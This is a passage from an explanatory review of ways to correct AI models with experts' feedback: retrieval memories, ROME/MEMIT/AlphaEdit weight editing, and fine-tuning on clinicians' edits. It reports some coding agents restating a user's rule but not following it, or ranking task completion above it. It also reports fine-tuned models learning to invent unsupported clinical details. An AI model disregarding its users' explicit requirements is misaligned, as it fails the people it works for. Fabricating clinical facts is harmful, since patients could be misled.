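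A later chatbot built on the same software had more trouble getting experts to respond. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a trial in which 20 community health workers in Rajasthan used the chatbot for about three and a half months, with 15 nurse-midwives as the experts. The chatbot forwarded only the questions it could not answer, sending each to several nurse-midwives. It took the majority view and asked additional nurse-midwives if there was a tie or fewer than three relevant replies. Doctors approved additions to the store. The nurse-midwives agreed to answer only 1,491 of the 6,915 requests they received, or 22%.

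Voting keeps contradictory answers out of the store, but it also suppresses legitimate differences and lets through any mistake that most of the voters share. Under this design, a confident wrong answer reaches the nurse-midwives only if a health worker raises it. In a pilot, field staff found nine inaccurate answers among 374. Three came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, for example about doses. The team added answers verified by doctors and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates, which works as long as the newest entry is right.

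### A good rule in the wrong place

CataractBot stores corrections as ordinary text. FD-SCoPE, the system for questions about cancer trials, turns them into short computer programs. Roy Choudhury and colleagues had it group the corrected values by type of question, such as questions about dosing schedules. A language model then writes a program to reproduce the values in each group. If a group contains at least six different values, the system withholds 30% of them and accepts the program only if it reproduces at least 90% of the withheld values and at least 90% of the others. The simulated corrections to 299 questions produced 24 programs.

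These rules also worked on trials that had played no part in the corrections. When the researchers used corrections from only half of the trials, the accuracy of individual values for the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had not just memorised answers.

The acceptance test could not prevent the collapse on the 17 anti-VEGF questions because it checked each program only on its own type of question, where the rule that caused the collapse presumably worked well.

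The average F1 score over all 1,201 held-out questions still rose by 7.0 percentage points. The score on the anti-VEGF questions fell by 94.1 points, but this changed the average by only

17 ÷ 1,201 × (−94.1) ≈ −1.3 points

Without the failure, the gain would have been about 8.3 points. Someone who saw only the 7.0-point gain would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Ten of the 31 question types improved by more than one point, 20 hardly changed and one collapsed.

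The average also depends on what people ask. The other 1,184 questions gained about 8.5 points on average, so these corrections would have lowered the average score for anyone who asked about anti-VEGF drugs in more than about 8% of their questions.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that experts should have to approve the learned rules. No clinician used the system in this study, so we don't know whether one would have caught the problem. The problem would be hard to spot by reading the program, which was correct for its original purpose. A list of the answers the rule was about to change would probably be easier to judge.

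### Having a correction and following it

Even when the right entry reaches the model, the model may not act on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 142 corrections that one person gave coding agents over about two months, such as a complaint that an agent had left temporary files behind. They set aside 19 tasks with 29 requirements and tested six models on them, using rules based on the remaining corrections.

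| What the agent had | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a standard memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules in view | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in view | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during work | 70.1% |

The agents still failed to meet 45% of the requirements when they were shown every rule. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the failures weren't caused by having too much to read. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues call this failure to follow available rules the "access–compliance gap". The exact percentages reflect the preferences of one person, who was presumably a programmer, not a teacher or clinician.

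The TellOnce system determines the scope of a correction from the user's words. "Be detailed this time" affects only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. For each lasting rule, a language model records what the user wants, where the rule applies and any conditions or exceptions, and must support the rule with exact quotations from the user. It then compares the new rule with the existing ones so it can revise an old rule instead of adding a contradictory one. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the system doesn't activate a rule.

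The system then tries to prepare a check for each rule. A short program can check a simple requirement such as a word limit. A language model checks requirements that need judgement, using a written description of what counts as a violation. For example, if a user wants the agent to keep comments that explain why a piece of code does something odd, an edit that rewords the explanation passes, but one that deletes it fails.

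TellOnce tests the check before using it. It generates three to nine examples, including some that obey the rule, some that break it and at least one to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate call to a language model labels the examples without seeing the expected labels. The system activates the check only if these labels match the expected ones and the check gives the right result on every example. Checks can run before the agent acts, after it produces a file and before it delivers its reply. They can block an action or require a revision, up to three times per request.

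Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole process with three simulated users, who corrected the agents only during an initial learning phase. The table shows how often the agents broke at least one of the user's requirements in later tasks, on the ClawArena benchmark and on travel-planning tasks.

| | No memory | Best rival system | TellOnce rules as text only | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
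| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Checking reduced violations by about 15 points on ClawArena but by less than three in travel planning, where the agents already followed most of the written rules. Task scores stayed about the same. Even in the best ClawArena result, agents still broke at least one requirement in more than a third of the rounds.

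This measure counts the requirements that agents broke, so it would largely miss cases where an agent used a rule where it didn't apply, unless the mistake also lowered the task score. This matters because, when Stephan and colleagues tested older methods of learning from feedback, the methods that made a model follow feedback more closely also tended to make it apply the feedback in the wrong places.

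Corrections about how to do the work better carried over less well than personal preferences. After agents with TellOnce learned from 60 programming tasks, their first-attempt scores on 49 new ones rose slightly, from 36.4 to 38.2 with one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 with the other. Much of what a clinician or teacher corrects is probably closer to how to do the work better than to a preference about word counts. Such corrections are also harder to check, because a language model that checks medical advice may have the same gaps as the one that wrote it.

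The gap can persist even when the correction contains the full solution. After each failed banking task, Tablan and colleagues gave their agent the correct sequence of actions from the benchmark's answer key, and the agent stored a rule about what to do in that situation. Its success rate over four attempts was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory. But of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, the agent with memory failed 62 on all four attempts, even though the task was the same each time and it received the solution after each failure. The agent had to decide when to search its memory, so it may not always have done so.

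### What happens as the store grows

An organisation can keep its store when it changes models. Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large use the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and vice versa. The success rate was about 22 percentage points higher than with no memory for Mistral Large, and 7 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5. Experts therefore have more reason to write corrections carefully, because the corrections can remain useful after an upgrade.

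A larger store also produces more false matches. Suppose each correction has a 0.1% chance of matching an unrelated question. With ten corrections, about 1% of unrelated questions will bring up at least one. With 500, about 39% will, if the matches are independent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Many of these entries will not affect the model's answer. Limiting the number of entries retrieved per question also helps, but then an irrelevant entry can displace the right one.

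Some systems keep the store small by having a language model condense the entries into general lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of doing this repeatedly. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it update the lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, the model could solve only about half of the puzzles. It still solved all of them when it condensed all the solutions at once, so the piecemeal rewriting caused the decline, not the solutions.

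The rewriting merged lessons from unrelated tasks and removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as the senior surgeon removed the remark about glasses. Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and had dropped to 68% by the 400th step. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. Agents that could keep the original records were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything.

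If an assistant follows a wrong entry and then stores a lesson from the result, the new entry may contain the same error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the original entry doesn't by itself remove its influence. Deleting a bad correction therefore fully repairs the damage only if the program has tracked everything derived from it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that faulty records are often unavoidable even when people inspect the agent's work.

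Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged that in 184 of these cases (52%), the agent had followed a stored lesson that misled it. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and did not apply to the task in 41. In another 45 the agent misused a sound lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The agents had drawn these lessons from their own past work, so a store written by experts might contain fewer wrong entries. But the other 114 failures could have happened even if every entry had been correct.

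To fix this, the researchers linked each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent could check a doubtful one. With these links, agents failed 4.5% of the tasks they could normally solve without memory, compared with 6.5% when they had only the lessons. When the agent was rerun with no memory, it failed 9.7% of them, because agents don't behave identically each time. Anyone who counts the side effects of a correction needs a rerun like this for comparison, or chance failures will look like damage. For an expert's correction, the linked record would be the original question, the wrong answer and the expert's exact words.

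Software can't yet be trusted to remove harmful memories from the store by itself. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests a stored memory on relevant, irrelevant and borderline tasks to see whether it does harm. The system did better than the other methods tested and was right in about 75% of 1,079 cases, but its accuracy was only 64% when each category counted equally.

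For now, a retrieval memory is best suited to local facts that answer recognisable questions, such as how long to wait before a head bath. Someone also has to maintain it. The senior surgeon in Bangalore approved 205 entries in 24 weeks. At that rate the memory would gain more than 400 entries a year, and the surgeon would have to check each new entry against all the earlier ones for contradictions.

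## Editing the model's weights directly

Weight editing avoids the search that a retrieval memory depends on, but someone has to work out which of the model's several billion parameters to change and by how much.

### Layers as a store of keys and values

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each token separately, using two matrices, or tables of weights. The first matrix turns the token's list into an intermediate list, and the second turns that into the numbers the feed-forward part adds.

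In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this calculation is almost identical to looking something up in a memory. The intermediate list acts as a key, k, and the output is the value stored under it, W × k, where W is the second matrix. Changing a stored fact would therefore mean changing W so that a particular key returns a different value.

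### Changing one fact with ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues turned this idea into an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It works on facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead.

The researchers first had to locate the right layer. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on a sentence about the Space Needle that it should complete with "Seattle", and saved its intermediate results. They ran it again after adding random noise to the numbers representing the subject, which usually stopped it from giving the right answer. Then they repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved result at a time to see which ones made the model answer "Seattle" again. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability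 of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single result at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, so ROME edits one of those.

ROME next finds the key, k\*, by running the model on short texts that end with "the Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averaging the intermediate lists at the subject's last token. The key therefore depends on the subject, not the relation.

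ROME then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer returns it. The search also penalises values that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer returns now. C, the covariance of the keys, describes the directions in which the model's existing keys tend to point. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, called a rank-one matrix. The division scales the change so that the new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\*.

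### How one edit reaches other facts

The edit changes W for every key, not just for the Space Needle's. For another key k, the layer's output moves by this share of the gap:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

If C is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and k\* has length one, the share is the dot product of the two keys. For example, if k\* = (0.8, 0.6) and another subject's key is (1, 0), the dot product is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so the other subject receives 80% of the change. If the edit adds 10 to one output number for the Space Needle, it adds 8 to the same number for the other subject. Later layers determine whether that is enough to change the answer.

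C is meant to reduce this interference. Suppose existing keys use the first direction much more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.2, 0.6), and the other subject's share falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.52, or about 38%. But the output for a key of (0.6, −0.8), which the simpler version would not have changed, now moves by 69% of the gap in the opposite direction. The formula minimises the total disturbance over the keys the model normally uses, so it can disturb an unusual key more than the simpler version would.

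Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They make a good test because the model can't have learned them already. Across 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. When the researchers reworded the prompt, it did so 96.4% of the time. On similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements lowered this figure to 40.4%.

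These are very good results for a single fact, but the edited model also wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME handles one fact at a time and begins to deteriorate at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. It stacks the keys of all the new facts into one matrix, K₁, and the gaps between their wanted and current values into another, R. The change to W is then

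Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ represents the keys already in use. ROME forces its one new value to be exact, while this formula accepts small errors in the new values so as to disturb the old ones less. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

After MEMIT made 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time, or 88.6% with reworded prompts. ROME, which made the same edits one after another, scored about 50%, the same as chance. However, MEMIT lowered the score on similar subjects, which the edits were not meant to change, from 83.5% to 73.7%.

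A hospital's corrections arrive over months rather than in one batch of 10,000, so the order and grouping of the edits matter. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model's score on similar subjects fell continuously as edits accumulated. It also lost some of its earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

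Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting the directions an edit can use. Their method collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that these keys do not use, known as the null space. It then multiplies the planned change by a matrix P that removes everything outside those directions. Since ΔP × K₀ = 0, the protected facts keep their old values:

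(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If every protected key in the two-number example were a multiple of (1, 0), the edit could use only the second number. The subject that received 80% of the change, and then 38%, would receive none.

Real keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as if they were empty. Its mathematical guarantee of protection therefore holds only approximately, and it is based on a sample of facts. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in successive batches of 100. The model preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Even with AlphaEdit, the score on similar subjects dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%.

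### Letting the model write its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores hold up in ordinary use. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three popular question-answering collections and edited models on questions the models had answered wrongly. The editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual tests. When one model had to answer as it would for a user, the average success rate was 38.5%.

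The usual tests helped the model a great deal. They used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have begun with "Albert", it still receives "Wilhelm" and can earn credit for the rest. Testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, gave credit for partial matches and asked the question in the same words as the edit.

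In the realistic test, the model received an instruction before the question and wrote until it stopped naturally. Another language model then judged the whole reply. Edited models often began correctly and then went wrong. One gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, then said that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the answer over and over, which readers might tolerate.

These are the success rates for Llama 3 8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE and GRACE put edits in added components.

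| | Single edits, old test | Single edits, realistic test | 1,000 successive edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

A 69% fix rate for a single fact would still be useful, especially since single edits had only minor side effects in this study. The results in the last column are much worse. FT-M did best there but left only 0.4% of the unrelated answers intact.

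Yang and colleagues made those 1,000 edits one at a time, which is the hardest case for MEMIT. An organisation could instead save up its corrections and apply them to the original model in one batch, which worked better. But neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% with 1,000 edits at any batch size tested.

### Damage that the usual scores miss

The Mirage study did not include AlphaEdit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued editing. By 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time. By 10,000, GPT-J had returned to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%, but the other two had not recovered. The researchers could not say whether GPT-J's recovery was real. Over the same 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near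 0.1, and the model became worse at telling which requests to refuse.

The edited models produced poor text even at 2,000 edits. After Suresh and Hariharan fixed a probable fault in the published code, the unedited models produced better text, but the edited ones were still incoherent. The researchers could not tell whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible.

*HiEdit* (2026) presents a newer method that picks different layers for different facts, and reports that it preserves both old and recent edits to Llama 3 8B through 20,000 successive edits. In one of the paper's own examples, the model is asked which series the Hyundai i20 belongs to, answers "supermini", and then keeps repeating a question about the "Hyundai Supermini". A test that cut off the output after "supermini" would score this as fully correct, which suggests some caution about the reported results.

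Editing a model's weights can also make it worse at using retrieved documents, the other main channel for corrections. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and then asked it about facts that nobody had edited. For each question, a search step supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, and the model edited with MEMIT answered 45.4% correctly. The edited model's MMLU score had fallen only from 62.8% to 60.5%, so an ordinary knowledge test would have revealed little of the damage. The test with documents was deliberately harsh, since real searches don't usually return a misleading document every time. But an organisation that edits a model's weights and also keeps a store of documents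 should test the two together.

MMLU scores fell to about the level of guessing in three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, while the usual measure of edit success stayed at 100%.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such widespread damage. A model's internal signals are strong in some directions and extremely weak in others. If the signal in one direction typically has a size of 10, an edit that adds 0.02 there hardly matters. If it typically has a size of 0.01, the same edit is twice as large as the signal. This shows where a model is fragile, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the weak directions carry anything important. In their experiments, editing the parameters consistently harmed core abilities, and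 a simple retrieval system did better.

Nearly all of these models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and the oldest date from 2019. Larger current models might tolerate more edits, but the harm is hard to rule out without testing them.

### Medical facts

Early tests in medicine resembled CounterFact. *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024) describes one test set made by replacing facts from a medical database with false ones, and another based on entrance-exam questions.

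Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, set a harder test with exam questions that the models had answered wrongly. They checked whether an edited model answered the question correctly, whether it could apply the fact to a new clinical scenario, and whether it kept its right answers on unrelated topics. These are the results for single edits to Llama 3.1 8B on one set of exam questions:

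| | Edited question | New scenario | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

The exam questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. MEMIT scored barely above that, although earlier work had reported success rates over 90% for general facts. The loss of unrelated answers was also far greater than Yang and colleagues saw after single edits, but the two tests differ too much to say why.

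Chen and colleagues got better results when they inserted an explanation instead of just the answer. The model wrote the explanation itself from a reference text, and performance rose by an average of 6% to 11%, depending on the model. This fits with the experiment in which AI agents learned more from explanations of a mistake than from the right action. A clinician's correction may therefore work better here too if it includes a reason.

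Repeated edits damaged the models' performance far too soon for a hospital to accept. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.9% on a school mathematics test before editing and 0% after 100 edits with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, it scored 76.5%, but 100 AlphaEdit edits lowered accuracy on other medical questions by 9.5% for Llama and 28.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### What an expert would have to supply

ROME and MEMIT require a correction to have a subject, a relation and a new object, as in "The hospital pharmacy closes at six." Most people don't phrase corrections this way, and Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the subject of every question in their collection.

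Many of the corrections that experts want to make don't fit the form MEMIT edits, which is a fact about a subject. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT doesn't cover procedural, mathematical or linguistic knowledge, or reasoning about space and time. That excludes the rule about reversing an inequality sign. A teacher's request not to give away an answer is also excluded, because it isn't a fact about a subject. The doctor's advice to avoid oily food after cataract surgery could be written as one, but how long the advice applies would probably be lost. The doctors in Bangalore mostly added information and seldom changed a fact, and their additions might fit if each gave one subject one new property.

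Correcting even a simple fact may take several edits. The methods store facts in one direction, so changing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" doesn't change the model's answer to "Who is the CEO of Apple?" An edit may also fail to change other facts that follow from the edited one.

Several corrections about one subject, such as a drug's dose and its side effects, are also awkward. The key comes from the subject alone, so a single stored value has to serve them all. In an example from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method designed for such cases had changed a fact about Imo State, in Nigeria, but when the question was phrased as an instruction, the edited model named Poland instead of the new answer. One set of weights also can't easily hold different answers for doctors who disagree, as those in Bangalore did about head baths.

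The expert would also need a developer to run the edit. Editing requires direct access to the weights, which ChatGPT and Claude don't give their users, so the organisation would have to run an open model itself. Meng and colleagues needed a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory for GPT-J, and two for a model with 20 billion parameters. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours for 10,000 edits, or under three seconds each, so computing time is not the main obstacle. The developer has to choose which layers to edit and what settings to use, and a method that works on one model may fail on another. AlphaEdit, for example, failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2, probably because their layers have a different design. When the organisation replaces its model, the developer has to make all the edits again.

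No practising teacher or clinician used weight editing to correct an assistant in any of these experiments. The researchers took their edits from databases, exams and collections of questions. The closest case is *MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for medical models that process images as well as text, in which experts verified the edits. We therefore have no measurements of what happens when a nurse writes a correction in her own words and a developer turns it into a subject, a relation and an object.

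## Fine-tuning the model on experts' corrections

Fine-tuning can use whatever the expert wrote, such as a rewritten reply or a draft with one dose changed, whereas weight editing needs each correction as a subject, a relation and an object. Both methods change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, a training program goes through many examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the model more likely to produce similar text, rather than calculating the change for a particular fact.

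### Training on the corrected answer

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input, such as a patient's notes, with the corrected text. The model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …)

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the corrected text, p₂ its probability for the second, and so on. Suppose a doctor changed a drug to paracetamol, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1 at that point. The word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.1.

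The sum covers every token, including those the doctor didn't change. Training on a long note with one corrected dose therefore also reinforces the rest of the note, including any mistakes the doctor missed.

Users may also repair a draft only partly. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model a text that is still far from the best one. Preference training avoids this by using the draft as well. It assumes only that the corrected version is better than the draft. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reduces

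loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(corrected) ÷ π₀(corrected)) − log(π(draft) ÷ π₀(draft))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how close the model stays to the original.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the corrected text and halves that of the draft, the difference in brackets is log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. But the loss would fall just as far if the corrected text became half as probable as before and the draft an eighth as probable. Preference training can therefore make a model less likely to write its draft without making it more likely to write the expert's correction. Some developers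 add the supervised loss to the preference loss, which counteracts this.

Misra and colleagues also score drafts by how much users edit them. They train several models, each with a different method, and gradually favour the one whose drafts users change least. In tests with simulated users, combining methods this way worked better than relying on one kind of feedback. They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because people want their own work to come out right, and they give an unedited draft a perfect score. The physicians who sent patients faulty replies unedited presumably wanted good replies too, but their drafts would have received that same score.

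Models seem to learn more easily from smaller changes. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked in a reply and say why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a training pair of a reply and a slightly better version of it. Training on these pairs worked better than training on people's preferences between two whole replies, or on pairs of an original reply and its complete rewrite.

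### Low-rank adapters

Adjusting all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so developers often train a low-rank adapter instead. They leave a weight matrix W as it is and add the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many as W. Training changes only the numbers in A and B. With a rank of 1, BA has the same form as the change ROME makes, but it is learned through training rather than calculated with a formula.

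An organisation can store an adapter in a separate file and remove it to restore the original model exactly. But this removes all the corrections the adapter learned. If one of 500 corrections turns out to be wrong, the developer normally has to retrain the adapter without that correction.

A separate adapter for each correction would avoid this. Stephan and colleagues trained adapters on single pieces of feedback and added ten pairs of them together. Each combined model followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as the separate models followed one, with no more unwanted change. A hospital would need to combine hundreds of adapters, which Stephan and colleagues did not try.

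### An example does not state its scope

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to solve 2x + 6 = 14 and it replies "x = 4". The teacher replaces this with "What could you subtract from both sides first?" She may want the chatbot never to give final answers, or to withhold them only until the pupil has tried. She may want either rule to apply only to equations. The training example is the same in each case because it contains only the pupil's question and the new reply, neither of which includes the teacher's reason.

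More examples help only if they distinguish between these possibilities. Ten more equations answered with hints would fit all of them. An example in which the chatbot gives the answer after a pupil has tried twice would rule out "never give final answers", but a teacher who corrects only mistakes will not provide one, because the chatbot already handles that case well.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods and ranks them by how much of the original feedback they keep. Preference training keeps the least, because it records only which of two replies the expert judged better. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method at the other end of the range, which trains a model on replies together with the full wording of the feedback on them. The developer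 can then ask the model for the kind of reply that earns favourable comments. Keeping the wording preserves the expert's reason if she gave one, but Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong.

### What clinicians' edits contain

When a hospital uses AI to draft notes, clinicians edit the drafts before signing them, so the hospital collects corrections without asking for any. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether these edits are suitable for training a model. Five of the six researchers worked or interned at Abridge AI, which makes this kind of software.

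The researchers examined 30,000 anonymised encounters from several American institutions, covering more than 50 specialties. Each encounter included both the draft assessment and plan and the clinician's edited version. A language model divided the differences between the two versions into "atomic edits", each the smallest change made for a single reason. The researchers used these edits and earlier studies to build a taxonomy around three questions.

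| Question about the edit | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change clinical content? | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: prose becomes bullet points |
| Does the model's input support it? | Grounded: adds a diagnosis from earlier notes | Ungrounded: adds a test result the model never received |
| Would clinicians in general want it? | Global: corrects a wrong fact | Personal: changes "year old" to "y.o." |

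Clinical edits can correct a fact, add something missing, remove something unnecessary, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds. Any of these edits can be ungrounded but still accurate, because the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. Their automatic tagger flagged 57% of notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 encounters and confirmed 80% of the flags (0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%). The calculation leaves out any ungrounded edits in notes that the tagger didn't flag. With only 20 encounters checked, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about a third to just over half, but such edits are common even at the lower end.

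Training on corrections that add information missing from the source notes is risky because the model can't derive that information. If the edited summaries keep reporting potassium levels that were not in the notes, the model can reduce its loss by writing plausible levels, so it learns to make things up even though the edits were all true.

This affects only some of the information that experts add. When a doctor in Bangalore told the cataract chatbot how long patients should wait before a head bath, the answer applied to other patients too, so a model could usefully learn it. Learning a test result would be less useful because it applies to only one patient on one day.

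### Training on raw and filtered edits

Hospitals do not publish clinicians' edits, so Jeong and colleagues made semi-synthetic ones from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. This gave 3,302 to 4,775 training examples, depending on the model.

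Eleven nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of the edits, with three people judging each one. The majority judged that all 25 were reasonable, that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary, and the other four changed no clinical content.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on its edited summaries, using low-rank adapters. They scored agreement with the clinicians' summaries from 0 to 1 by comparing medical terms, and rated factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

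| | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

All three models came closer to what clinicians write but became less accurate. A hospital that measured only agreement would have judged the training a success. The researchers had removed unsupported claims from the reference summaries used in this comparison, but that doesn't penalise a model for details that match the reference and have no support in the notes it received.

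GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and the patient's notes, and labelled every atomic edit. A program then undid the edits labelled ungrounded and kept the rest. Models trained on these filtered summaries kept much of the gain in agreement and lost little or no accuracy. Qwen's summaries also grew from an average of 109 words to 220, so the model did not stay accurate by writing less.

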